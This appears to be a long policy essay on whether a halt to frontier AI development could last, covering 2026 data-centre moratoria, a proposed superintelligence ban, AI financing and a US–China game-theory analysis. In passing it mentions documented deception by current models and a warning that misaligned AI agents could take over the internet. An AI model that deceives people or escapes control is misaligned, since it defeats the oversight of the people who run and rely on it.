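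Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that many voters were thinking first about the cost of groceries and petrol. Democrats did well in many races that year, and candidates who opposed data centres often benefited from a wider victory that had other causes. Despite heavy spending by the industry's allies, the results do show that candidates could safely oppose data centres, even in Texas.

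### Moratoria now in force

New York has the only statewide pause. Its legislature voted on 4 June for a one-year halt to permits for data centres using more than 20 megawatts. News From The States reported at the time that Governor Kathy Hochul, who was up for re-election, preferred to leave the matter to local governments. On 14 July she signed an executive order with a higher threshold. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), it pauses environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write common standards.

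Maine nearly became the first state to enact a data centre moratorium, but its governor vetoed the bill in April. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. The North Dakota Legislature, citing a national association of legislatures, counted 15 states with moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session. Only New York's had led to a statewide halt by summer 2026. Legislators have become much less eager to subsidise data centres, however. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that incentives made up about 11 percent of the data centre bills in the 2026 legislatures, down from 32 percent in an earlier set of bills.

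Most of the pauses are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to stop new data center construction. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) cites a count of almost 40 local governments in Georgia that had approved some form of moratorium. Georgia has 159 counties and more than 500 cities and towns, so a developer there still has many places to try. The pauses are also short. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously for one that lasts 150 days and exempts existing projects.

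Nothing has stopped in Texas yet. Hinojosa takes office in January, when the legislature also meets, and legislators could end her pause within months by passing the protections she wants. It is also unclear how much she could block alone, since many decisions belong to local governments or to state commissioners who serve fixed terms.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill is the opposition's most ambitious demand in Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person at most mental work).

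The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to it before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. A person who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty". In their summary, the sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

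Besides defining superintelligence broadly, the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Researchers have documented deception in today's models, so a strict regulator could apply that clause to products now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but the summary does not define the "advanced AI" whose development would pause.

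Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Other critics of the industry were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". On the day Sanders announced his bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler offered a much weaker alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

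The Sanders and Casar bill had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to start again. The new Congress may be friendlier. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda "on day one". The president could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

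### Do voters object to AI or to data centres?

David Krueger argues that the midterms were a revolt against AI development itself and that voters want it paused. If he is right, November's majorities could support a halt to development as well as a construction freeze. If voters mainly object to data centres' effects on their water, electricity and land, a company could win many of them over by paying for its own power and building elsewhere.

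The voters' stated reasons favour the local explanation. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise from cooling systems, large sites and strain on the grid. Hinojosa's campaign emphasised water, electricity and secrecy. In Georgia, Democrats won seats on a body that has power over electricity bills but not AI models. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing, a complaint about fairness that tax breaks for a factory could also have provoked.

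But the ballot measures can't settle the matter, because a town has no power to regulate how OpenAI trains a model and its residents can vote only on the building. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that blocking data centres gave people a tangible way to fight back against rich technology companies. Some politicians take the same approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which contains Sanders's construction freeze and went to a committee in March, aims to protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and its first finding is about warnings of catastrophe.

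The polls about AI are therefore better evidence for Krueger than the election he cites. Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast, and their worries about jobs and human control don't depend on where the computers are located. Krueger adds that most support American companies pausing unilaterally until Congress acts, including 70 percent of Democrats. That pause would also have an end point, unlike the indefinite moratorium he wants. The CBS poll suggests that few voters would choose an indefinite moratorium unprompted.

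He is right that the hostility extends well beyond power bills, but treating it as a mandate for the moratorium he wants is wrong, or at least premature. Pollsters could test this more directly by asking people whether they would still oppose a data centre that supplied its own electricity, used little water and trained more capable models.

### Does blocking a site stop the work?

A data centre for training AI models can be a thousand miles from the company's offices and users, as long as it has land, electricity, chips and a fast connection. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that New York's pause may do little to slow national growth in the short run. The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026) reports that after Hinojosa won, the main industry group said its members would keep building, and Trump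 said he would work with states that wanted the projects. In 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to speed up permits and open up federal land, where town bans usually have little force.

Nuclear protesters had an advantage over opponents of data centres. Utilities served particular regions, so a utility blocked from building a reactor in New York could not easily build one in Wyoming instead. New federal safety rules also raised costs nationwide, whereas local bans on data centres mostly leave costs elsewhere unchanged.

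But a developer that loses a site may have to wait years for another grid connection. A year's delay can hurt an AI company more than a year's interest, because rivals release better models in the meantime. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in New York when Hochul acted. Many of them would probably never have reached construction, but the figure is several times OpenAI's total capacity.

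Blocking sites in Texas would matter more than blocking them in New York, because about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to go to Texas, and only Virginia has more working data centres. If Texas, Ohio and Georgia all stopped approving sites for several years, companies would struggle to replace them quickly within the United States. They would still have their existing data centres, though, and some would build abroad. So far, blocking sites has mostly changed where data centres are built.

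### How deep does it go?

The opposition is broad. It includes most Democrats, about half of Republicans, rural Texans, union supporters and some AI company employees. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, appeared at the same AI conference in September. However, the coalition's members want different things, and some would drop out once they had cheaper electricity or better job protection.

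It is less clear how much AI matters to people when they vote. Data centres became a major issue in 2026 partly because candidates could connect them to the cost of living, as Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, did openly. The share of Americans highly concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, with much of the increase among Democrats. No campaign has yet shown that a candidate can win a large state mainly by promising to stop work on more capable models.

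The best reason to expect the hostility to last is that the AP-NORC poll found Americans under 30 more concerned about AI than those over 60. Young Italians, by contrast, were the most willing to end their country's ban on nuclear power. Data centres also stay in place for decades, so neighbours who dislike the noise or the bills will keep noticing them.

However, most of what the opposition has won will expire soon. Local pauses last months, governors' promises depend on legislatures, and New York's order ends by July 2027 unless the state extends it. Officials there will then have the standards they said they needed, and opponents will have to explain why construction should remain stopped.

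## Could a halt survive the money invested in AI and the demand for it?

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after American communities voted against data centres, Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of the companies that lost a technology to public opposition had far less money at stake. But a halt would stop only work on more capable models, so customers could keep using the ones they have. At least at first, the companies and their investors would lose much more than their customers.

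### Revenue, spending and debt

AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculated that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is much higher than its sales over the past twelve months. Run rates also leave out most of the people who benefit from AI, since hundreds of millions use it every day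 and most pay nothing, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The companies that own the data centres are spending far more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

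Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue.

Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest cloud data centres, will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double what they issued in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chipmakers and data centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

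Ordinary savers are exposed to AI through the stock market. Anyone whose pension tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, already owns shares in Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, compared with $3.8 trillion for Microsoft and $3.6 trillion for Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It has not joined the index yet, but if it does, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, and more voters will have a stake in its growth.

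### How the stakes compare with earlier cases

A technology can greatly benefit society without making anyone rich. This matters because companies lobby for profits they expect to collect, and seldom for benefits that go to everyone else.

| Technology | Value to society | What companies stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cheap cooling, which substitutes could also provide | About 2% of DuPont's revenue |
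| Modified crops in Europe | Small savings for most European farmers | About $300 million a year in American maize sales |
| German nuclear power | €3–8 billion a year, for the first reactors to close | About €73 billion in extra profit from longer reactor lives |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year | Almost nothing that a company could collect |
| Covid challenge trials | Billions or trillions of dollars, if they had brought vaccines forward | Little, since governments had already ordered doses |
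| Frontier AI | Unknown, but vast if AI can replace most labour | Run-rate revenue of about $131 billion at two companies, and the growth investors expect |

The values for geoengineering and challenge trials are rough estimates from AI Impacts. When AI Impacts compared these cases with AI, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, and it expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Revenue figures since then support that expectation. Germany's nuclear exit also deprived a powerful group of large profits, but that group was a few power companies whose shares mattered little to most people's savings.

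However, the $131 billion comes from existing models, which companies could still sell during a halt. A halt would mainly destroy the expectation of growth. Investors valued Anthropic at more than 21 times its annualised revenue on its first day, which makes sense only if they expect it to become a much larger business.

### Campaign money and its results

The industry's most visible resistance so far has come through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Committees focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The money came from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and two founders of the investment firm Andreessen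 Horowitz, wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

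Leading the Future mostly avoided close races after that primary. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that AI committees had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. It also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

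Some reports give a much larger total of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Their costliest defeat was in Ohio, where cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

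AI money may still threaten a halt despite these losses. Republicans did badly everywhere, so many of the industry's candidates would probably have lost anyway. Donations to candidates in safe seats can also buy goodwill without changing any result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups use such donations to reward loyal politicians. It also argues that much of the groups' influence came from legislators' fear of them, which the defeats have weakened.

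The AI industry has hardly begun to spend on politics, though Sam Altman said in October that AI money there was clearly not working. The $79 million amounts to about one dollar for every 9,000 that the four largest investors plan to put into equipment and buildings this year. Money also tends to matter most when voters are not watching. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But few of them will follow a regulator's hearings on which models count as "advanced", where a well-paid lobbyist could make a halt ineffective without repealing it.

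Anthropic's funding of Public First does not make the group a supporter of a halt either. Anthropic wants safeguards, but it has also signed contracts for computing capacity that it can afford only by growing.

### Overriding the states

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would help the industry more than winning a few seats. A single act of Congress could cancel every state's AI rules and replace them with weak ones that states could not strengthen. The industry has tried this before, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for years.

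Congress can override local decisions about buildings too. In 1996 it barred towns from using the supposed environmental effects of radio emissions as grounds for rejecting mobile phone masts that met federal emission limits. A similar law for data centres could undo many of November's votes. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are unlikely to pass one soon, but a single law would be enough, and a future majority might accept one in exchange for modest safety rules.

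### Growth and pensions as a threat

Opponents of a halt would also warn of an economic crash, and can now cite an example. On 5 November, as investors reacted to the election results, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent. The hundred largest companies on that exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The wider S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Voters had only restricted some buildings, so a law against training better models could cause a much larger fall.

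That is a serious political obstacle, because retired people notice when their savings shrink and know whom to blame. It is less conclusive as an economic argument. A fall in share prices does not destroy factories or skills, and some of the lost value was based on profits that might never have come. AI investment has supported global growth, but the Bank of England thinks it may also be raising interest rates for governments, households and other businesses by adding to the demand for capital. With less AI construction, some of that money would be available for houses or power lines. The switch would take time, though, and electricians in Texas would lose work before anyone else benefited.

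### Would today's models be enough?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made an early case that people could do without more capable frontier systems. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), he called for an indefinite cap on the computation used to train and run a model. He argued that people could get "nearly all of the benefits we really want" from systems at most modestly more capable than those of early 2024.

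Part of Aguirre's case rests on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. He observes that when a task is defined precisely enough to score the results, developers can probably train a machine to do it better than most people. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists design drugs, and other narrow systems help forecasters predict the weather. A halt could allow this kind of work to continue, though much of what scientists and doctors do is hard to score.

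Existing general-purpose models could supply more of the benefit, because most organisations are still learning to use them. Factories had electric motors by the 1880s, but the largest productivity gains in American industry came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. If AI follows a similar course, businesses could spend a decade or more finding better uses for the models of 2026.

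The past three years are a reasonable test of this argument, and the result is mixed. If the world had adopted Aguirre's cap in February 2024, customers would still be using models at about the level of GPT-4. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, mostly from models the cap would probably have ruled out. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as businesses adopted the older models, but buyers did not consider those models good enough once better ones were on sale.

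Under a halt, though, models better than today's would not be on sale. People fight much harder to keep something they rely on than to get something they have never had. Few Americans campaigned for supersonic flights they had never taken. In this respect, a halt in frontier AI would be easier to sustain than bans on CFCs or working reactors, which took away things already in use.

Exemptions would also make a halt easier to sustain. Europe's limits on modified crops spared imported animal feed, so livestock farmers had no reason to fight them. A halt that spared existing models and narrow systems would give hospitals, software firms and most users little reason to oppose it. Developers, chipmakers and their investors would still object, but with fewer allies.

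### Why the industry would not accept the substitute

A halt would hurt AI companies much more than their customers, who would still benefit from existing models. If nobody could build a better model, slower developers would catch up with the leaders, and profits would shrink as prices fell towards the cost of running the machines. DuPont, by contrast, could expect to gain from restrictions on CFCs because its replacement chemicals sold for more.

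A halt might benefit developers in one way, by ending a large expense for all of them at once. Each spends heavily to train models that its rivals soon match. American tobacco companies probably benefited similarly after 1971, when a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising saved them from having to outspend one another. But unlike those companies, AI developers have trillion-dollar valuations to justify and have committed to renting data centres for years to come.

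Competition is also a weaker objection to a legal halt than to a voluntary pause. Voluntary pauses are hard because a company that paused alone would lose customers quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within about a year, which shows how fast customers can move. A law that stopped every developer at the same time would remove this problem, at least within the countries it covered.

The hardest reply to answer is that the largest promised gains depend on AI that nobody has built yet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider what would happen if AI could do most of the work that people do. Economies cannot easily produce more workers today, but they could produce more computers and use the extra output to buy still more of them. In one of their models, with no technological progress at all, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if

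*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that society saves and invests. They estimate *c* at roughly $15,000, from hardware prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. The condition then holds if society saves at least a fifth of its output, as many countries do. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in under three years. No narrow system or better use of existing models could replace that.

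Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of such growth by the end of the century at about even, but they warn against confidence because it lies far outside the conditions in which economists have tested their models. They also doubt that regulation could prevent it, because a lasting restriction would generally need worldwide coordination against very strong incentives. If such growth is possible, a ten-year halt would postpone enormous wealth, and some people would die waiting for treatments that faster research could have found.

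Yet this argument may persuade economists more than voters. The growth comes from replacing human workers, and most Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll rejected a world without work. Patients with incurable diseases would be more effective opponents of a halt. Like the infertile couples who wanted IVF, they know what they are missing, though they could not be sure that a better model would cure them.

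### If the money ran out first

Public hostility might also stop construction without a ban, through the financial system. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes financial problems in one place more likely to spread.

Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. Trouble at either company can then hurt both. The financing is opaque partly because a hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow the money for a data centre, which the hyperscaler promises to rent for years. The debt does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent. The Bank thinks commitments like these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

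A local ban could help reduce investment in data centres by delaying their construction. A developer still owes interest while its data centre is delayed, as American utilities did on half-built reactors. Lenders see the risk and charge higher interest rates, and the weakest borrowers cancel their next projects.

CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rents them to AI companies, lost 10 percent of its market value on 5 November. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default rose to a record of about $1.27 million. If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money in a default, as traders usually assume, that price implies roughly a two-in-three chance of default within five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for taking on the risk.

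Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Goldman Sachs found that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned capacity, according to Stanciuc. In September, before the election, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, though large sites were already under construction in the state, including a 6.4-gigawatt one meant mostly for Anthropic.

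But the voters did not cause the financial weakness. Interest rates had risen since the summer, investors were already doubting the returns on AI, and the Nasdaq had been falling since early October. On 16 November it fell another 2.5 percent, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reports that the head of the US Federal Reserve said that day that his staff were modelling three scenarios for AI, including one in which a disappointing payoff drags down share prices.

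So far the shock has not stopped much. Shares in Amazon and in Alphabet, Google's parent, each fell only 2.2 percent on 5 November, because the companies can pay for data centres partly out of their other businesses. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, cut his forecasts after the election and thought at least 10 percent of planned American AI data centres would never be built. He still expected the large technology companies to invest over $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic's flotation succeeded while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). A funding crunch would therefore hit borrowers like CoreWeave long before it reached the companies that do most frontier work.

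### Would a financial stop last?

If AI investment crashed, the resulting slowdown would probably last a few years. When the telecoms boom collapsed in 2001, dozens of companies went bankrupt after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. New owners bought the cable cheaply, and internet traffic kept growing. AI chips wear out and go out of date much faster than cable, but someone would still buy a bankrupt data centre company's chips, quite possibly a leading developer that could then afford more of them. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres throughout, so even a severe crash would slow frontier AI more than halt it.

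A longer stop is possible if AI itself disappoints. Funders sharply cut spending on AI research in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after systems failed to do what their makers had promised, and each "AI winter" lasted for years. The industry had few paying customers to keep it going then. Now it has many, and a longer stop would require them to conclude that AI was not worth its price.

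Slowing demand and rising costs kept American nuclear power from recovering after its financial trouble, whereas demand for AI is growing fast and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time. A crash alone would not prevent AI developers from starting again once lenders returned.

Opponents could use the interval after a crash to pass a law. Investors would already have taken their losses, so the warning about pensions would be less persuasive, and companies would have less to spend on campaigns. But voters might blame the opponents for the crash, and a government facing high unemployment would be tempted to subsidise construction.

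## Would a halt in one country hold if others carried on?

A law that stopped every American developer at once would end the competition among them, but their Chinese rivals could keep working. Donald Trump and Dario Amodei disagree about slowing AI down, but both cite China as a reason not to stop. The strength of that reason depends on what each government expects to gain from being first, and on whether it could tell if the other was cheating on a halt.

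### Two states and two choices

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to halt frontier AI development or continue it. This table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first. Higher scores are better.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by halting and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

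The result changes with what leaders believe. The next table gives one state's score under the original assumptions and three others.

| What happens | Original | The winner dominates | Any builder loses control | Each can see cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It continues alone | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| It halts alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Best choice | Continue | Continue | Halt | Halt, if the other will |

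If the winner gets 10, the loser gets nothing, and a mutual halt gives each side 3, then each side in an even race expects 5. Neither would want to halt, even under an agreement it fully trusted. A state would prefer to race whenever its chance of winning was above 30 percent. At least one of two rivals must have a chance of 50 percent or more, so at least one would always refuse to halt.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if any builder would lose control of the AI, continuing gains nothing, because everyone gets a payoff of 0 as soon as anyone continues. It argues that people who think nobody can stop the race have not understood this.

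Few leaders are that certain. Suppose instead that each project has an independent chance *p* of a catastrophe that gives everyone 0, and that the original scores apply otherwise. If B halts, A expects 4(1 − *p*) from continuing, which is less than the 3 it gets from halting once *p* is above 25 percent. If B continues, A expects 1 − *p* from halting and 2(1 − *p*)² from continuing, so halting is better once *p* is above 50 percent. A leader who put the risk at a third would therefore halt only if the other side did, while one who put it at 60 percent would halt even if the other side continued.

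Detecting cheating matters because the other state can respond by resuming development. Suppose the states receive the original scores every year for ten years. If both keep to the halt, each gets 3 a year, or 30 in total. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until it is caught and 2 a year after that, so its total exceeds 30 only if it hides the work for more than five years. But detection does not help if leaders expect the winner to dominate, because they would rather race than halt.

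### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

Trump talks as if the gains from leading in AI are large and the risks small. He refused a slowdown to keep America's lead over China, and said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but thought losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

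Amodei (2026) takes the danger more seriously but still rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So his position depends on his estimate of *p*, and new evidence could change it.

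Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead would bring dominance. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The second question is awkward for Amodei, whose first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

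Beijing rejected the slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese had some grounds for suspicion. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

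Chinese officials do worry about AI. That same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay on six risks, including one to the regime's security (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer suggests that Beijing's refusal has more to do with geopolitics than with any permanent view, and may soften if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

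### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The true gap may be larger, since American companies have stronger models they have not released.

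China's closeness to the American frontier may depend partly on American work. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" models such as Claude and GPT, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

One study in Hatz's review combined models of arms races with models of competition for patents and found that a race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. It also found that spending on safety can increase overall risk if it encourages a state to deploy an immature system sooner.

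### Talks without limits

In September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the AI Dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

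The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

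On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His government had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

An incident channel is still useful, because news of a rival's accident gives a government evidence about *p* that its own laboratories might not provide. But the two countries have not agreed to any limit on how capable a model either may build. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

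### Could opposition inside China matter?

Polls show that most Chinese people like AI, but they provide little evidence of how many would support a halt. If opinion turned against AI, opponents would have no contested elections, independent courts or uncensored press to help them push for a halt.

Public anger sometimes changes Chinese policy. In July 2013 the city of Jiangmen in Guangdong cancelled a uranium-processing plant after residents marched against it. The government dropped its zero-covid rules within weeks of street protests in late 2022, though the economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading. Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to AI. In 2009 regulators certified two strains of insect-resistant rice as safe, but many people distrusted modified food, and the government kept the rice out of commercial farming for years. From 2023 it approved dozens of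 modified maize and soya varieties to reduce reliance on imports.

In these cases the state gave way when it had little to lose or when conceding served its own interests. China's leaders would lose a lot by giving up frontier AI, which they regard as central to their economy and their rivalry with the United States. Mass unemployment might worry them enough to restrict how companies use AI, but a ban on replacing workers would not stop a laboratory from training a better model. Fear for the regime's security seems more likely than protest to produce a halt in China.

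### The case for stopping alone

Some reasons for an American halt do not depend on what China does. If each project is dangerous enough, closing the leading ones makes everyone safer, as the calculation with *p* shows. An American halt would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new models to distil and new methods to copy. If AI Impacts is right that few countries can advance a technology on their own, a halt in the leading countries would also slow progress in the others.

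The United States could also keep its advantage in hardware. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not help China catch up. Washington could halt development at home and keep restricting chip exports to China, which would slow Chinese progress more than a halt alone.

One country's restraint may also lead others to follow, as it did when the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958. But Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

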